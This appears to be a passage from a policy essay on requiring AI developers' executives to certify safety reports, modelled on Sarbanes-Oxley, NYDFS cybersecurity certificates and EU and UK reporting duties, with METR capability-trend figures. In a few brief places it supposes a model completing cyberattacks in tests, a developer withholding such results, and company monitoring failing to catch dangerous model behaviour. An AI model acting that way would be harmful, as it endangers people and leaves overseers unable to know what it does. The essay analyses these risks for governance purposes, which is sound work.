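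The Supreme Court partly answered the vagueness objection in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where it wrote that requiring proof of knowledge can make a vague law fairer, since someone who knows he is breaking a rule has had notice of it. An executive can know that a sale in the accounts never happened, but he can't know whether a model meets a definition of safety that doesn't exist yet. The objection is therefore strong against a certificate of safety but weak against a certificate that lists the tests the company ran, because an executive can know whether the list is accurate.

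Well-informed people can also disagree about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. An executive could have certified any of those interpretations in good faith. For decades, accountants tolerated similar disagreements but made companies disclose which method they had used. An AI developer could likewise be required to name its method and publish the inputs, though secrecy would limit what it could publish.

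Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what an executive knew. They failed to prove it against Richard Scrushy, although hardly anyone disputed that the accounts were false. In a case about an AI model, the defense could dispute both whether the certification was false and whether the executive knew it was.

But a false report can cost an executive money without a conviction. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Code, 2010) applies when misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay any bonus or stock award they received in the 12 months after the false figures came out, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. In *SEC v. Jensen*, the appeals court held that the misconduct need not be the executive's own. A similar rule for AI could require executives to repay bonuses when a developer has to correct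 a safety report because an employee falsified a result. It would also give executives a reason to resist correcting the report, so a regulator would need the power to order a correction.

The last argument for waiting is that early rules can entrench bad practice. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many proposed thresholds for frontier models predated "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and would have missed them. Ziosi describes the same risk as one side of a dilemma, the other being that delay could leave society exposed to serious harm.

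The danger comes mostly from numerical limits and test methods, though, and a certificate doesn't need either. Section 302 still requires executives to certify the same few statements as in 2002, while the SEC, the PCAOB and the FASB have rewritten many of the definitions those statements depend on. Congress could require a signature on AI safety reports and leave the definitions to a body that can change them faster.

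### The case for going first

Liability gives companies a reason to want standards. When the SEC proposed in 1988 and 2002 that companies report on their internal controls, many commenters asked for evaluation criteria, and the 2003 rule required companies to use such criteria.

Ball warns that if developers face liability before standards exist, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first ones, based on whatever facts happen to reach court. Few cases would produce a precedent, because most injury suits end in settlement or dismissal. But he was writing about negligence suits over misuse of a model, where a jury has to decide how careful the developer should have been. In a suit over a false certificate, the jury has to decide whether a statement was true, which is much easier if the statement is narrow.

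Standards can also develop without liability. Gadinis points out that in 2023 Anthropic published the first policy tying safety tests to capability thresholds, and that two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. But each company can rewrite its own framework.

A stronger reason to impose the duty to certify first is that it forces companies to keep records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. If a developer deletes the transcripts of its failed tests in 2027, no one can recover them when a standard is published in 2029. A late standard does less harm in accounting, because a company that kept its invoices can often recalculate an old profit under a new rule.

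A certificate also gives an auditor something definite to check. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, explains that financial audits review claims that managers have already certified. An AI evaluator often must first work out what the company is claiming. One idea NTIA drew from public comments closely copies section 404. Public companies that build or use AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would attest to the result.

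Finally, an executive can certify many useful facts without a standard, such as who approved a release, or that the published scores came from the version the company released. In section 303 of the 2002 Act, Congress also banned company officers from misleading their auditors, and it could protect AI evaluators in the same way. But an executive could sign a long list of true, narrow statements about a dangerous model, and the public might take the list as proof of safety.

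### How the arguments fared in accounting

The four times when American law required a signature or a duty before the standards were complete support both sides:

- **1933:** Congress made people liable for false accounts before accountants had written their principles, and the resulting filings exposed differences that helped to produce common rules, but only after decades of argument.
- **1941:** Auditors had to state that they followed accepted standards, and their institute published a general statement of those standards six years later.
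- **1977:** Congress required adequate controls fifteen years before companies had criteria for judging them, and fear of admitting a violation helped defeat the SEC's attempt to make managers report on their controls.
- **2002:** Executives could certify their accounts immediately because GAAP existed, but certifying controls stayed confusing and expensive until at least 2007.

When a duty came before its standards and still worked, three conditions helped. Members of an existing profession could testify about normal practice. The SEC could define a missing term, or threaten to write the rules itself if accountants didn't. Most errors were in dollar amounts, so people could at least argue about their size. All three conditions were present for the 1977 law, but the SEC twice failed to follow through on its plans for reports on controls. A regulator therefore has to be willing, as well as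 able, to fill gaps in the standards.

AI has the beginnings of a profession in evaluators such as METR, but it has no common unit of harm. The lack of a regulator is the most serious gap, since no federal agency can yet write binding safety standards for frontier models. New York has perhaps come closest to having one. Its RAISE Act creates an office to oversee frontier developers. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which has collected certificates from companies since 2018.

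### Three newer duties outside financial reporting

Those certificates concern cybersecurity. NYDFS regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, and its cybersecurity rule took effect on March 1, 2017. Under NYDFS's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.21* (2017), firms had to start certifying compliance on February 15, 2018. Most of the rule requires fairly specific steps, such as encrypting customers' data and reporting a serious incident within 72 hours, so New York wrote much of the standard and the duty to certify at the same time. Other regulators copied the rule, and according to NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), it became the model for the Federal Trade Commission's rule on safeguarding customer data.

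The first certificate had a design fault. A firm had to certify that it "is in compliance," and the form gave an executive who knew of one unfixed gap nothing truthful to sign. NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) changed this. The firm now files one of two statements by April 15 each year:

- It certifies that it "materially complied" during the previous year, and must have enough documentation to demonstrate it.
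- It acknowledges that it did not, lists every section it failed to meet, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that it has finished them.

The firm's top executive and its head of information security must both sign, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. The second option partly addresses the fear, which arose after 1977, of admitting to weak controls. An admission in New York can still lead to a penalty, but the executive no longer has to choose between filing a false certificate and filing none.

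NYDFS has enforced the rule mainly through settlements with companies. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* describes how two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million in 2021. First Unum had set up multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, but a configuration error let more people bypass it than the company intended. Linklaters thought the regulator might have forgiven the error, but not the certificate of compliance that followed it.

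Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs* reports a $2 million penalty in August 2025 for Healthplex, an insurance agent, after an attacker got into an employee's email. The mailbox held more than 100,000 emails with sensitive information, according to Steptoe's *Three key takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex settlement*. The regulator alleged that Healthplex lacked multi-factor authentication for web access to its email, took about five months to report the incident, and improperly certified compliance for several years. In April 2026, two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million for violating the rule, according to NYDFS's *Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow Secures $2.25 Million Cybersecurity Settlement with Delta Dental* (2026).

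All three cases followed a security incident, so they tell us little about how many false certificates come from firms that haven't been hacked. They do show that a regulator can enforce a certificate when the underlying facts are simple. Investigators could check whether Healthplex had turned on multi-factor authentication without having to agree on how secure the company was overall.

The European Union required assurance before adopting its own standard for it. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires large companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, and to have an auditor or other approved firm check the report. The first companies reported in 2025. The directive had given the European Commission until October 2026 to adopt an assurance standard, so the firms that checked the first reports used national or general international standards,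 along with nonbinding guidelines.

They could do this partly because the law asked only for limited assurance, in which the checker reports that nothing it saw suggested the report was wrong. An existing profession also made the early duty workable. The EU had planned to consider later requiring reasonable assurance, a higher level. After companies complained about costs, it dropped that plan in early 2026, exempted most of the companies the directive would have covered, and postponed the assurance standard to 2027.

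Britain's new duty is the least specific of the three. Under the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code, a listed company's board must declare whether its material controls were effective at the end of the financial year, and describe any that were not. The duty applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, a year after most of the code took effect. It covers operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting. Each board decides which controls are material, the code doesn't require an auditor to check the declaration, and a company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

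Most companies will publish their first declarations in 2027, so it is too early to judge them. Anyone designing an AI certificate could learn from them, because boards will be declaring on controls for which accountants had no accepted idea of a material weakness in 1992. If the declarations are nearly identical, that will be evidence for writing criteria first.

### Section 302 rewritten for a frontier developer

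A lawmaker could adapt section 302 by replacing the financial report with a safety report. The table follows the statute's statements, which differ slightly from those in the SEC's form.

| Section 302 | Version for a developer's chief executive | Could he sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed this safety report. | Now |
| 2, falsehoods | As far as I know, it contains no untrue statement about our tests or safeguards. | Now |
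| 2, omissions | As far as I know, it leaves out nothing material about catastrophic risk. | Needs a standard |
| 3 | As far as I know, the results fairly present what the model can do and how it behaves. | Needs a standard |
| 4A | I am responsible for our controls over testing, security and release. | Now |
| 4B, staff | I have designed these controls so that serious safety findings by our staff reach me. | Now |
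| 4B, models | I have designed these controls to ensure that I learn of any dangerous behavior by our models. | No one could |
| 4C and 4D | We evaluated the controls within the past 90 days, and this report gives our conclusion on whether they are effective. | Needs a standard |
| 5A | We have told our outside evaluator and the board about every significant deficiency and material weakness. | Needs a standard |
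| 5B | We have told them about any falsified or hidden test result that involves managers or staff with a significant role in safety. | Now |
| 6 | This report discloses any significant change to our controls since we evaluated them. | Now, if he lists every change |

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests for dangerous skills on a new model and publishes 38. In one of the missing tests, the model completed a cyberattack in 3 of 50 attempts. If the report says the 38 were the only tests run, that is false, and anyone with access to the company's records can prove it. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether a 6 percent success rate is material. The Supreme Court's test for materiality is based on investors. An AI law would need one based on the people a model might harm, and no court has developed that.

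The same result causes a problem under statement 3. If another team can get the model to succeed in 20 of 50 attempts with better prompts, the developer's score was accurate but the developer was wrong about what the model can do. Until there is a standard for how hard testers should try, each signer has to decide what "fairly present" means. Statement 5A has a similar problem, because developers have no accepted way to grade a gap in their testing. Developers could at least make that statement without exposing trade secrets, since Anthropic has already shown METR evidence while barring METR from publishing it.

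The original statement 4B requires controls that "ensure" other people in the company pass material information up to the officers. An executive can design a reporting channel for staff, and an evaluator can test it by asking employees what they found and checking whether it reached the officers. At an AI developer, though, models do much of the work. Anthropic, for one, has told investors about gaps in its monitoring. An executive in that position could not truthfully certify that he will learn of everything the models do.

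Under section 302, officers do not certify that their company is sound or that its shares are a good investment. A lawmaker who made AI executives certify that a model is safe would be asking for a kind of promise that Congress did not require in 2002.

### A three-year wait

COSO took three years to write its framework, and the European AI standards due in 2025 have taken longer. METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would double ten times in three years (36 ÷ 3.6), making it 1,024 times as long.

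METR's older estimate, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives longer doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days over its full data. The table applies each doubling time to a 27-hour horizon and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 times | about 14 working years |
| 131 days | 8.4 | about 330 times | about 4.5 working years |
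| 197 days | 5.6 | about 48 times | about 8 working months |

The trend may not hold, and small differences in the rate matter over ten doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how METR's method treats the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a change of up to 10 percent in either direction from the 3.6-month figure could put three-year growth anywhere from about 550 to 2,200 times. The reanalysis also could not rule out a bias from METR timing more skilled people on the harder tasks.

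Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends exaggerate what models do in practice. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's figures with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the forecasts by only five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so useful ability in messy work may be improving much more slowly than benchmark scores.

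This is somewhat reassuring about the danger, but not about the standards. Safety tests resemble benchmarks more than office work, so they probably become too easy at roughly the faster rate. COSO could spend three years on field tests because a company's controls in 1992 worked much as they had in 1989. An AI standard that specified particular tests at the start of such a project would be written for models that nobody used by the end.

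Other duties go out of date more slowly. A developer will still need to keep test records, protect its weights and tell its board about bad results when its models are far more capable. Ball similarly proposes regulating the company instead of the model, since developers already update models almost weekly. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to introduce duties like these soon and to keep test scores out of the statute.

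### Fixed standards, private certifiers or staged duties

A fixed standard gives the signer the clearest notice of what is required and makes companies easiest to compare. New York's cybersecurity rule suggests that fixed standards work for concrete precautions. They work badly when the right test changes every few months, or when companies can design around a numerical threshold, as they did with the FASB's 3 percent test.

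Ball would have competing private bodies write the standards. A government commission would license the bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for injuries or losses caused by users who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would not have to use these bodies, unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, expects competing certifiers to update their methods faster than a government agency would.

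Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have reason to avoid a lax certifier. But with only a handful of frontier developers, one certifier might cover most of the industry, and the commission might hesitate to remove protection from all of those developers at once. Accounting has had a similar problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, because regulators can't easily put one of the four remaining large firms out of business.

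Ball's plan also doesn't require an executive to sign anything. It could be combined with certification, with the executive certifying the facts and the private body judging them.

Staged duties would start with what people can already certify and add more as the standards improve. New York did this with its own rule. In 2017 it required "effective controls," which could include multi-factor authentication. The 2023 version requires that authentication, or an approved equivalent, for anyone using any of a firm's information systems, with a narrower duty for small firms. ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 compliance* dates the last of the new requirements to November 2025, two years after the amendment took effect. For AI, the stages might be:

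1. At first, the chief executive signs the statements marked "now" in the table above. The company keeps its test records for five years and names the methods it used.
2. Once common testing procedures exist, he also certifies that the company followed them.
3. Once there are criteria for grading faults, he states whether the controls are effective, and an outside evaluator attests to it.

The hard part is deciding what triggers each stage. If the law sets a date, the date may arrive before the standard does, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. If the law waits for the standard, developers who help write it can delay the duty by working slowly. The law would avoid both problems if it set a date and required a regulator to issue a temporary standard if none existed by then. The SEC's 1937 threat to write accounting principles itself worked in much the same way.

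Later stages are also easy to cancel. The EU dropped reasonable assurance, and California dropped the outside audits in SB 53. If the first law included every stage, a legislature could still repeal one, but it would have to do so openly.
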